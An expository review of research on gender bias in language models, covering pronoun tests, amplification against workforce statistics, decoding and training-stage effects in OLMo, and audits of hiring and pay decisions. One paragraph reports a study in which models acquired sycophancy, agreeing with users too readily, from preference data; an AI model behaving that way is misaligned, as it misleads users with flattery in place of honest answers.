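Other tests leave out the second person and let the model choose the pronoun. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 45 jobs into 20 new sentences, such as one about a cashier who receives compliments for "her" or "his" friendly manner. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Google models in several ways. In one, the model filled a blank. In another, it saw only the beginning of the sentence and supplied the next pronoun. In a third, it compared two complete sentences, one with each pronoun, and picked the likelier. The researchers also asked for lists of first names for people in each job. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

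female share in the output = intercept + slope × women's share of the job

A model that mirrored the American workforce would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The fitted lines for GPT-4o give these values:

| Way of asking | Slope | Job with 10% women | Job with 50% women | Job with 90% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the blank | 0.96 | 0% | 38% | 76% |
| Continue the sentence | 0.75 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
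| Compare two sentences | 0.33 | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| List first names | 0.35 | 23% | 37% | 51% |

The same model can look biased towards men or towards women depending on how the question is asked. For a job with equal numbers of men and women, one model chose "she" 38% of the time when it filled a blank and 85% of the time when it compared finished sentences. The other three models showed the same reversal. Döll and colleagues conclude that the way of asking matters more than the model, and the slopes relating each model's choices to the share of women in a job support this. The direction of the slope was the same with every method, because all the models chose female pronouns and names more often for jobs with more women.

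*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) presents OccuGender, a test that guards against this problem by combining every job with 50 different prompts. Half of the prompts ask about gender directly, and the other half invite the model to continue a text about, say, a friend who is a firefighter. The jobs are 20 of the most male and 20 of the most female in the American workforce. The current version covers ten freely available models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the newest from 2024. For the male jobs, the models gave male answers 84% to 100% of the time to the direct questions and 73% to 94% of the time in the continuations. For the female jobs, they gave female answers less often, 54% to 86% and 55% to 87% of the time respectively.

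No model exaggerated women's actual 89% share of those female jobs, but some exceeded men's actual 94% share of the male jobs when asked openly. The stereotype therefore looks stronger for men in OccuGender and stronger for women in the doctor and nurse sentences. One reason is that OccuGender counts "they" and similar answers separately, which lowers the other shares. Another is that OccuGender goes from job to gender, while the doctor and nurse sentences go from gender to job. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) also found that almost all of 22 models associated jobs with the stereotypical gender. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45% of their completions about stereotypically female jobs and "he" in under 4%.

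### The test on later models

*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) repeats the four-version design most closely, using Italian prompts. It combined five base sentences with three pairs of jobs whose Italian names don't reveal gender, and tested each of the 60 resulting prompts 30 times on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the pronoun was "she", GPT-4o-mini chose the assistant over the manager 97% of the time and Gemini always did. When it was "he", GPT-4o-mini chose the manager 94% of the time.

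Between the school principal and the teacher, GPT-4o-mini usually chose the teacher for both pronouns, 93% of the time for "she" and 68% for "he". Plausibility or some other preference evidently mattered here, but the pronoun still changed the rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 91 for the manager and the assistant. The study tested only three pairs, so it can't show how common either result is. Every pair was a boss and a subordinate, so it also can't separate gender from rank. The prompts demanded a short answer, which discouraged the models from pointing out the ambiguity.

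WinoBias itself is still in use. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) ran it on five freely available models, first in correct English and then with mistakes typical of English learners. Learners usually make errors in 10% to 20% of the words they write.

| Model | Accuracy, fits stereotype | Accuracy, contradicts it | Gap in points | Gap with errors in 20% of words |
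|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 59.8% | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7% | 70.7% | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7% | 78.7% | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3% | 83.9% | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 | 10.4 |

Within the Qwen family, the gap shrinks steadily as the models grow. Mistakes in the text widen it, because they reduce accuracy mostly on the sentences that contradict the stereotype. In one of these, a carpenter stops a housekeeper and helps "him". The Mistral model correctly chose the housekeeper in all ten attempts when the sentence was clean, but chose the carpenter in eight of ten when it was garbled. The equally garbled sentence caused no trouble when "her" replaced "him". The model seems to rely on the stereotype when the grammar is hard to read. A bias test in flawless English will therefore understate the bias that people who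 write imperfect English encounter.

A model can also resolve unambiguous sentences accurately and still strongly favour one gender for a job when the pronoun is ambiguous. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) separated the two types of WinoBias sentence and measured how much more often a model picks a job with one pronoun than with the other, averaged over 40 jobs. When Llama 3 8B answered without worked examples, the difference was 7 points in the unambiguous sentences and 49 points in the ambiguous ones. For the larger Llama 3 70B, it was 3 and 17 points. The larger model resolved 97% of the unambiguous sentences correctly even when the answer went against the stereotype, so a test limited to those sentences would have found little bias.

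These results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2026, and the nearest evidence on those models comes from a different task. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) had ten models assign a gender to stereotypically masculine and feminine phrases, and scored them on how often they went against the stereotype. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored only about 0.1 for both kinds of phrase. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones, so it assigned feminine phrases to men far more readily than masculine phrases to women. These models clearly still associate certain phrases with one gender, but it is unknown whether they would rely on a person's job to decide whom "she" refers to in an ambiguous sentence.

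### Ambiguity and women's names

Models newer than those of 2023 also failed to mention ambiguity. In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B 1,930 sentences about two people of the same gender, such as Matthew and Joshua. About half were ambiguous, and "mostly ambiguous" was one of the five permitted answers. People used that answer much more often for the ambiguous sentences than for the others. GPT-4o used it only slightly more often for the ambiguous sentences, and Llama did not use it more often for them.

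Because both people in each sentence had the same gender, a stereotype could not help a model choose between them. Yet on the sentences with a preferred reading, GPT-4o matched that reading 52% of the time when the names and pronouns were male and 35% when they were female. For Llama the figures were 48% and 29%, and for people 53% and 49%. The models were apparently worse in general at following text about women. Some of the errors with "she" in other tests may have the same cause and be unrelated to jobs.

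### Other people's pronouns

Nearly all these tests use a single sentence, whereas real documents contain many people and many pronouns. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five freely available models fill in "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender, such as a mechanic who calls a customer. When the models saw only that sentence, the choices of four of them correlated with people's ratings of how female the role is. The researchers then added a sentence before it containing a pronoun that referred only to the customer. That pronoun gives no information about the mechanic's gender, but in most models it became the best predictor of the pronoun they chose for the mechanic. The correlation with people's ratings disappeared in nearly every case.

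This result limits what the single-sentence tests can predict, but it doesn't show that the models are unbiased. A model that makes the mechanic female because the customer is female is still choosing the pronoun for a bad reason. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which examines the inner workings of ten models, suggests that the stereotype and the other person's gender may both influence a model at once. The experiment used short texts that state a technician's pronoun, mention a customer with a different pronoun and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model could fill the blank with the pronoun stated for the technician, the most recent pronoun or the one that fits the stereotype.

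To find out which of these a model uses, the researchers ran it on two texts that call for different pronouns. They copied a small part of its internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether the output switched as predicted. It switched often enough to show that all three influences exist inside the models. For the stereotype, the copying worked in 60% to 90% of cases at the best point in each of six models. No single influence explained the models' answers, but a weighted combination of the three predicted 91% to 99.5% of them. The stated pronoun and the stereotype were hard to separate, because both tie a pronoun to the job and seem to use overlapping parts of the model. The results fit the earlier experiment with John and Mary, where an explicit gender cue nearly always outweighed the stereotype.

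The same difference between stated and unstated gender appears when models do everyday editing. For *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short texts, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote in a journalistic or humorous style. When the original said "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it said "they" or had no pronoun, they often added a gender, typically "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she". In one case, Gemini added the phrase "nice lady" to a message about a social worker's visit that gave no hint of the social worker's gender.

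## Amplification beyond the workforce, and the training stages that produce it

To find out how much a model amplifies a gender skew, researchers subtract the skew in the reference point:

amplification = skew in the output − skew in the reference point

Skew usually means the distance from an even split. If women are 25% of a country's engineers but 10% of the engineers in a model's stories, the skew is 25 percentage points in the workforce and 40 in the stories, so the amplification is 15 points. If women were 75% of the engineers in the stories, the amplification would be zero, even though the model had turned a male majority into an equally large female one. Some studies therefore subtract the share of women in the workforce from their share in the stories, which gives −15 points in the first case and +50 in the second. This difference shows the direction of the change but not whether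 the skew grew. A difference of +10 points, for example, means a larger skew for nurses, who are mostly women, and a smaller one for carpenters, who are mostly men.

### How the choice of words can amplify a skew

The way a program picks words can cause amplification even when the model's probabilities match the reference point exactly. Suppose 70% of the people in some job are men, and a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. If the program draws words in those proportions, about 700 of 1,000 sentences will have "he", and the amplification is zero. If it always picks the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding, all 1,000 will have "he", and the amplification is 30 points. Sampling from the same model at a temperature of 0.5 gives "he" in about 84% of sentences.

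Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, saw an extreme version of this in GPT-2. They had it complete "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a" 1,000 times each. At the normal temperature of 1, it produced 228 different jobs for the man and 250 for the woman. At 0.1, it produced one for the man and two for the woman. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) also reports disproportionately high bias scores for GPT-2 under greedy decoding.

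The effect is harder to predict for whole stories, because the most likely word may not belong to the more likely gender. If a model gives the name Emily a probability of 0.2 and eight male names 0.1 each, sampling produces a man 80% of the time, but greedy decoding always produces Emily. Averages over many jobs can also hide the effect, since some jobs may become entirely female while others become entirely male. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) collected stories about 60 occupations from Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chatbot model. The share of women was 78.6% with sampling and 81.7% with greedy decoding.

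Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in a flexible order. At each step, the default program for one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4, the program is less likely to keep a proposed "she", and if it rejects the word, it draws again for that blank at a later step. They estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which turns a 40% chance of "she" into 22%.

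The order in which the program fills in words can matter even more. LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but the manager was a woman in only 21% of its stories about managers. Multiplying the odds of the majority can't reverse a majority, so something else must have contributed. The program fills in the words with the highest probability early, and these tended to make a male character more likely before it filled in the first pronoun. For jobs where the model gave men and women roughly equal chances, the male share was 55% when the program kept one word per step and 80% when it kept four. A researcher who counted only the finished stories would attribute all of the skew toward men to the model's training.

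### GPT-2 and the American workforce

Kirk and colleagues also compared American employment figures for 2019 with the output of the smallest version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They collected 7,000 completions of basic prompts about a man and 7,000 about a woman, and far more for prompts that added an ethnicity, religion or other attribute. Of the 50 jobs that GPT-2 named most often, 44 matched an official category. Half of the basic prompts were about women, so the researchers rescaled the results to a workforce that was 47% female.

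The share of women in each job was less skewed in GPT-2's output than in the workforce. On average, GPT-2 overestimated women's share by 8.7 points in jobs where fewer than 25% of real workers are women, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where more than 75% are. The exceptions included social workers, among whom it overestimated the share of women, and bus drivers, among whom it underestimated it.

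GPT-2 concentrated women in a few jobs more than the real workforce does. Its five most common jobs for women covered 41% of the women it described, while the five most common jobs among real American women covered 17%. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 described 11% of women as nurses, compared with about 4% in reality.

These results are compatible because the gender split in a job depends only on the ratio of women to men. In GPT-2's completions, 14% of women were waitresses and 4% of men were waiters, which makes the job 76% female after rescaling. If both percentages were a quarter as large, the job would still be 76% female, but far fewer women would be waitresses. A study that reported only the gender split in each job would not show this clustering.

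Some of the clustering may arise because the official figures divide work into 567 categories, while everyday writing uses fewer, more familiar job titles. But this should affect both sexes, and GPT-2 exaggerated the clustering more for women. Kirk and colleagues consider the clustering of women the more serious bias, partly because real women are also concentrated in fewer jobs than men, and female-dominated fields pay less than male-dominated ones that require similar skill.

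One proposed explanation for why GPT-2 underestimated segregation within jobs is that people write disproportionately about exceptions, such as female plumbers. This is plausible, but testing it requires the model's training text, which companies seldom publish.

### From training text to output

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could make that comparison for OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3, because its training text, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 jobs, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. For most jobs, women's share in the text was also lower than their share of the American workforce in that job.

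The researchers then collected over three million texts from the base model and two post-trained versions, one trained on example answers and the other also trained on preference comparisons. The table shows the share of women in each model's output minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Field | Base model | After example answers | After preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
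| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average over all fields | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model amplified the shortage of women in its training text. Post-training increased women's representation instead, but construction and repair work gained the fewest women, so the ranking of jobs by share of women kept much of its traditional order.

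On average, the share of women was 25 percentage points away from 50% in Dolma, 35 in the base model, 21 after the example answers and 25 after the preference comparisons. By this measure, the final model was as skewed as its training text, but often in the opposite direction. Both this figure and the +27.1 are needed, because the 25 doesn't show the reversal and the +27.1 doesn't show whether the jobs became more or less balanced.

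The base model's amplification is less certain than the table suggests. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found a problem with this kind of comparison when they studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures. Its images seemed to amplify the gender skew of the training pictures by 12.6 points. But the researchers' prompts never specified gender, while the training captions often did, especially when the gender was unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for pictures of female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

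In Seshadri and colleagues' example of engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. The share was also 10% among training pictures whose captions didn't specify gender, so the model had apparently learned from these how to depict an engineer when the prompt doesn't specify one. When they used only captions that left out gender and resembled the prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points.

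The same thing could have happened with OLMo 7B. Dolma contains sentences about "female engineers", while the prompts mentioned only an engineer. Thaler and colleagues also counted any gendered word in the same sentence as the job, so "the nurse called her husband" and "the nurse helped him" both affect the figures for nurses, though only the first reveals the nurse's gender. Some of the 8.5 points may therefore come from comparing different kinds of text.

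The change after post-training is much larger, but the prompts also changed. The base model continued fragments such as "The plumber works", while the post-trained versions answered requests to describe a specific person. Decoding settings and the tone of the prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, although the study tested no temperature below 0.7.

### OLMo 3 after each training stage

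Gadhia and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved copies) of the newer OLMo 3 7B: the base model and the versions saved after training on example answers, then preference pairs, then rewarded tasks. Each checkpoint wrote stories of up to 300 words about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education.

In half of the stories, the prompt specified that the person was male or female. There were 60 combinations of gender, education and occupation, with 10 stories per combination at each checkpoint and temperature. In the other half, the prompt left the gender open, so there were 30 combinations, with 20 stories per combination at each checkpoint and temperature. Across four checkpoints and four temperatures, each half had 9,600 stories, for a total of 19,200.

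To find out which gender a model had chosen when the prompt left it open, the researchers had another language model classify each story. They checked the classifier on the stories whose prompts stated a gender, and it matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

The main results are *odds ratios*, which divide the odds of a female character in one condition by the odds in another. If a base model writes about 50 women and 50 men, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.31 raises this to 2.31 women for every man, or 70% women. Compared with the base model, the odds ratio was 2.31 after the example answers, 2.77 after the preference pairs and 3.14 after the rewarded tasks. The effect on the percentage depends on where it starts:

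| Women in the base model's stories | After example answers (2.31) | After preference pairs (2.77) | After rewarded tasks (3.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

An odds ratio of 3.14 multiplies the odds of a female character by 3.14, not the probability. If the probability starts at 50%, a female character becomes about one and a half times as likely.

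Every post-trained version clearly wrote about more women than the base model did, and most of the shift had already happened after training on the example answers. The evidence for further increases in the two later stages is weak, although the paper describes a steady increase over all three. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.72 to 3.11 after the example answers, 1.65 to 4.65 after the preference pairs and 2.14 to 4.62 after the rewarded tasks. These intervals overlap heavily, and the analysis compares each stage with the base model, not with the stage before it.

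Occupation mattered far more than training stage. Relative to artists, an arbitrary baseline, the odds ratio for being a woman was 8.21 for secretaries and 0.006 for carpenters. If artists were evenly split, 89% of secretaries and 0.6% of carpenters would be women. Multiplying the carpenters' odds by 3.14 would still leave fewer than 2% women. Doctors (1.10), professors (0.63) and engineers (0.23) were closer to artists.

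The pattern resembles the one in the stories Chen and colleagues collected, where women were overrepresented but the jobs kept roughly their traditional order. The statistical model partly builds this pattern in because it gives each training stage a single multiplier for all 15 jobs, so it can't show whether the gap between two jobs narrowed during training. But the raw shares for each job show that carpenters and mechanics remained mostly male throughout.

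Compared with 2025 US employment figures, the models overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew with each training stage. Most nurses and secretaries are women, so overrepresenting women in these jobs amplifies an existing skew. In a mostly male job such as engineering, it first reduces the skew and may then reverse it.

The odds of a female character fell by 29% for each standard deviation increase in temperature, which was about 0.3 in this experiment. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.6, slightly more than training on example answers did. This fits how sampling works, since a lower temperature favors the more likely output and most of these jobs leaned female.

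For prompts that stated a gender, Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied between stories about the same kind of person. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Training on example answers increased the variety by 0.99 standard deviations for men but only 0.27 for women, which left the stories about women about half a standard deviation less varied. The gap stayed about that size after the later stages. Post-training thus produced more female characters when the prompt left gender open, but it also made stories about women more uniform than stories about men when the prompt stated the gender.

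Stories whose prompts left the gender open showed no such loss of variety. This may be because stating a gender makes it part of the story's subject. Che and colleagues found some evidence for this in their diffusion models. When the prompt specified the character's gender, about 3% of the stories remarked on it as unusual, compared with under 0.5% otherwise.

The study covers only one family of 7B models and only English prompts. Those prompts invited the model to fill in details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which may have drawn attention to gender. The researchers also chose the 15 occupations partly from a preliminary test of the base model, and deliberately included male-dominated jobs that the model portrayed as female. This could exaggerate the average gap between the stories and the workforce. It affects the comparison between training stages less, because every stage uses the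 same 15 jobs. The base model also overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 candidate occupations.

This last result is surprising because the base version of OLMo 7B did the opposite. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference, but the models' training also differed. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model, the later part of the base model's training included machine-written instruction data. A modern base model may therefore pick up some of an assistant's behavior before post-training.

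### Possible sources of the shift

Copying the gender balance of the example answers would not account for all the extra women. Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words in the 2.1 million examples and found 2,412,130 female and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7% (odds of 1.08, or 52% female words). A model that started with an even split and moved to match this ratio would write about 52% women, whereas an odds ratio of 2.31 takes it to 70%. Most mentions of the 15 occupations in the data were also associated with men, so copying those associations should have produced fewer women.

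These totals do not rule out the example answers as a cause, and they cover only part of the training between the base model and the next checkpoint. According to *Olmo 3*, the ordinary assistant version started from a reasoning version that had already been trained on other example answers. The extra women could come from either set of examples or from the rewording of the prompt.

Most instructions don't ask for a story about a worker, so the relevant examples may be too few to affect the totals much. Suppose that 6% of the gendered words come from stories about workers, that 80% of those words are female, and that the rest of the data is evenly split. Female words would then outnumber male words by 7.5% overall, which is almost the same as the real surplus, but the model would have learned to write mostly about women in the kind of text that the experiment requested.

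The count by occupation could easily miss such stories because the classifier processed only the users' messages. A request for a story about an engineer may give no gender, while the answer is about a woman named Sarah. Counting the main characters in the answers would be more informative, since training on example answers usually teaches a model to produce the answers, not the requests. The data is public, so somebody could also retrain the model without those stories.

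The rewording of the prompt could explain part of the first increase, but not any later ones, because all three post-trained checkpoints received the same prompts. If the later increases are real, the preference pairs are one possible cause. Preference training makes a model more likely to write like the better answer and less likely to write like the worse one, so its effect depends on how the two differ. Thaler and colleagues found more male than female words in both sets of answers used for OLMo 7B, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A model could therefore learn to mention women more often even though male words outnumber female words in both sets.

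For at least the reasoning version of OLMo 3, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers. If the large model writes about women more often than the small one, OLMo 3 could learn to do the same, even though nobody selected the answers for gender. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Models acquired it from preference pairs with neutral content, and OLMo 3 7B was among the models tested. This shows that preference pairs can transfer a trait unrelated to their content, but not that they transferred gender choices.

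Another model's preferences can also affect the rewards, because a simple program can't check the results of every task. *Olmo 3* lists 172,000 prompts for the ordinary assistant version, of which about 50,000 (29%) are general chat, and describes a language model that grades the quality of answers to such prompts. If that model gives slightly higher grades to stories about women, the training would reward those stories.

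Over-correction is another possible explanation. Developers may include training examples that counter stereotypes, and a model may generalise from them too broadly. People have suggested this for other results, such as the tendency of GPT models to attribute masculine phrases to girls. The OLMo 3 audit did not look for such training examples, so it provides no evidence for or against this explanation.

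### Whether a model should mirror the workforce

Even a complete explanation of the shift would not determine how many of the carpenters a model writes about should be women. Kirk and colleagues think models clearly should not exaggerate occupational segregation, but they leave open whether models should reflect or correct it.

The best argument for reflecting the workforce starts with employment figures, which are an external standard anyone can check. If a planner asks for 1,000 fictional residents to test a transport policy, a population in which half of the carpenters are women is wrong, and the mistake could affect the result. Any other target requires someone at the developer to decide how society should look. A model that matches the workforce also did not create the inequality it shows, and overstating the number of women in a trade may make their shortage harder to see. On this view,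 GPT-2's many female maids and few female plumbers were not evidence of bias in the model, because the real workforce was even more segregated.

Critics can reply that there is no single workforce to mirror, because the figures differ between countries and change over time, while a model serves users everywhere. A model also doesn't reproduce the workforce automatically. Dolma had a smaller share of women than the American workforce, and OLMo 7B's base model had a smaller share than Dolma. Matching the official figures would therefore require deliberate adjustment, just as an even split would, and someone would have to justify it.

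The argument from accuracy also fails to support mirroring the workforce when the goal is to guess each individual's gender correctly. Suppose that 70% of the people in a job are men and that a translator must choose "he" or "she" for individuals whose gender is unknown. Choosing "he" 70% of the time, to match the workforce, gives the wrong pronoun in 42% of cases. Always choosing "he" is wrong in only 30%, so the most accurate policy is complete amplification, which leaves no women in that job in the translations. Accuracy supports mirroring only when the output as a whole is supposed to represent a population.

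Readers don't treat most stories about carpenters as estimates of how many carpenters are women, but millions of such stories may influence which jobs readers can imagine themselves doing. Kotek and colleagues' objection that accurate output passes on the effects of past barriers also applies to fiction. These are good reasons not to use workforce proportions as the default in stories, but they don't show that an even split is right. Evidence that ordinary model output changes people's beliefs about jobs is still limited.

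Matching the actual share of women in each job would also not remove other gender differences. GPT-2 came fairly close to those shares but concentrated women in a few occupations. OLMo 3 could match them exactly and still write more uniform stories about women than about men.

The right target therefore depends on the use, and even for a simulated population the user has to specify the country and year. Che and colleagues say something similar about their method for controlling the gender of characters, which can either follow the model's probabilities or impose an even split. They call the even split a normative choice and say the appropriate setting depends on the application and the harm at stake. After post-training, OLMo 3's output matches neither the workforce nor an even split, since it has a larger share of women than the workforce in most jobs and almost no women in carpentry.

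## Decisions about job candidates and pay

Employers can use language models to score, rank or reject job applications, and applicants can use them to write CVs and suggest what salary to ask for. Many models treat men and women differently in these tasks, though usually only slightly. Researchers disagree about which gender benefits, and some of the largest studies contradict each other.

### How an audit works

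Economists have long tested human employers by sending them fictitious applications that are identical except for the name, then comparing how often each name gets a reply. Most audits of language models are gender swap tests in which the model acts as the employer and two copies of a CV differ only in the applicant's name. The model scores a single CV, decides whether to interview the applicant, picks the better of two CVs, or estimates a salary.

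How large a bias looks depends on the question the model is asked. Suppose a model's preference for women adds 0.02 points to a woman's score on a ten-point scale. If the model scores two equally good CVs separately and in whole numbers, both get an 8, which hides the preference. If it has to pick one, the woman could win every time, because nothing else separates the candidates. Forced choices are therefore good at detecting a preference but exaggerate its practical importance, since real applicants are seldom exactly equal.

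Some researchers give each fictitious applicant random qualifications and a random name instead of building matched pairs. Over many thousands of CVs, differences in qualifications between men and women average out.

### Audits that find a preference for women

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He had 13 of them write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For each job description, a model saw two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to pick the better candidate. It then chose again between the same two CVs with the names swapped. The models picked the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. All 22 had a statistically significant preference for women, and the preference extended across the 70 professions.

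Exchanging the names matters because most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first. A model that always does so picks the man once and the woman once, and so does a model that always picks the better CV. Only a model that follows the names picks the same gender both times. Therefore

share of women picked = 50% + ½ × (pairs where the woman wins twice − pairs where the man wins twice)

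A share of 56.9% means that, out of every 100 pairs, the woman won both times in about 14 more pairs than the man did. In most pairs, the order or the content of the CVs could have determined the outcome.

When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, women's average score was only negligibly higher than men's. So an employer who uses a model to rate each applicant separately might see almost none of the bias found in the forced choices. In those choices, adding a line that stated the candidate's gender strengthened the preference for women. The preference disappeared when "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names and each label stood for men and women equally often.

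*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An and colleagues, VoxDev, 2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious, randomised CVs from 0 to 100. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All five gave women higher scores than men, in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. On average, its scores were therefore about 0.45 points higher for women than for men, but an audit of gender alone would have missed that Black men scored lowest.

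A gap of half a point out of 100 matters when many applicants score close to the pass mark. If the mark is 80, which about 35% of the applicants reach, the gaps raise the pass rate by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men. These figures imply that roughly one applicant in twenty scores within any given one-point range near the mark.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) invented candidates who differed only in name for 6,007 real American entry-level job postings. They asked 13 models whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without first writing out any reasoning. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of candidates, with one man and one woman in each pair.

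GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured men. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, which makes men's acceptance rate 1.92 percentage points higher. Ten of the twelve models from 2024 or later favoured women, by between 0.18 points for Gemma 4 31B and 5.80 for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model in the older generation, and An and colleagues found that it favoured women. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and An and colleagues asked it for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no.

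Several smaller audits also found that models favour women. *Auditing large language models*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports that models gave slightly higher ratings to women and to candidates who were not white. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), *JobFair* audited ten models and found seven biased against men in at least one of healthcare, finance and construction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three. But *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, by Busetta and Campolo, found no gender bias in any of six models, though three showed signs of ethnic discrimination.

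The usual explanation for a preference for women is over-correction in post-training. Gaebler and colleagues suggest it, and An and colleagues list it as one of two likely causes, along with the training text. Gao and colleagues found some indirect evidence for it. The models that favoured women also tended to favour Black applicants, as we would expect if the two preferences had a common cause. But GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in their test even though it had also gone through post-training, so post-training cannot be the whole explanation. A better test would be to run the same audit on a base model and on each later version of it, as Gadhia and colleagues did with stories.

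### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found that most of the models they tested favoured men. They tested six freely available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 332,044 English-language job advertisements from an Indian government portal. The prompt described two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X and Ms. X, without providing CVs, and the model had to recommend one for an interview.

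The results varied widely between models. Ministral 8B recommended the woman for 1.4% of the jobs and Gemma 2 9B for 87.3%. Llama 3.1 8B was the most balanced, at 41%, and declined to choose in 6% of cases. About 2% of the advertisements explicitly specified a man or a woman, and the models mostly recommended a candidate of that gender.

When the candidates differed only in title, the choice depended largely on the job advertisement. Llama 3.1 was more likely to recommend the woman when the advertisement mentioned writing, career counselling, empathy or flexible hours, and the man when it mentioned coding, hardware, supervision or night shifts. The words in an advertisement accounted for nearly half of the variation in Llama's probability of recommending the woman. The models also tended to recommend men for construction jobs and women for personal care jobs.

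A model that recommends women for 1.4% of jobs can hardly distribute them widely, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi separated the overall preference from the sorting by occupation. They adjusted each model's cut-off until it recommended women for exactly half of the jobs, and then calculated the *dissimilarity index*:

D = ½ × Σ |share of all women in occupation i − share of all men in occupation i|

Suppose a model places 60% of women in care work and 40% in construction, and men the other way round. D is then ½ × (20% + 20%) = 20%, so a fifth of the women would have to change occupation to match the men. The actual values ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma, which was also the model most likely to recommend women.

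After the same adjustment, most models recommended women for jobs with lower advertised pay. The gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral, but the older Llama 3 recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. The paper gives these gaps in logarithmic units. The gaps are differences between jobs and do not show that a model would offer a woman less for the same job. They cover only the 36% of advertisements that stated a salary.

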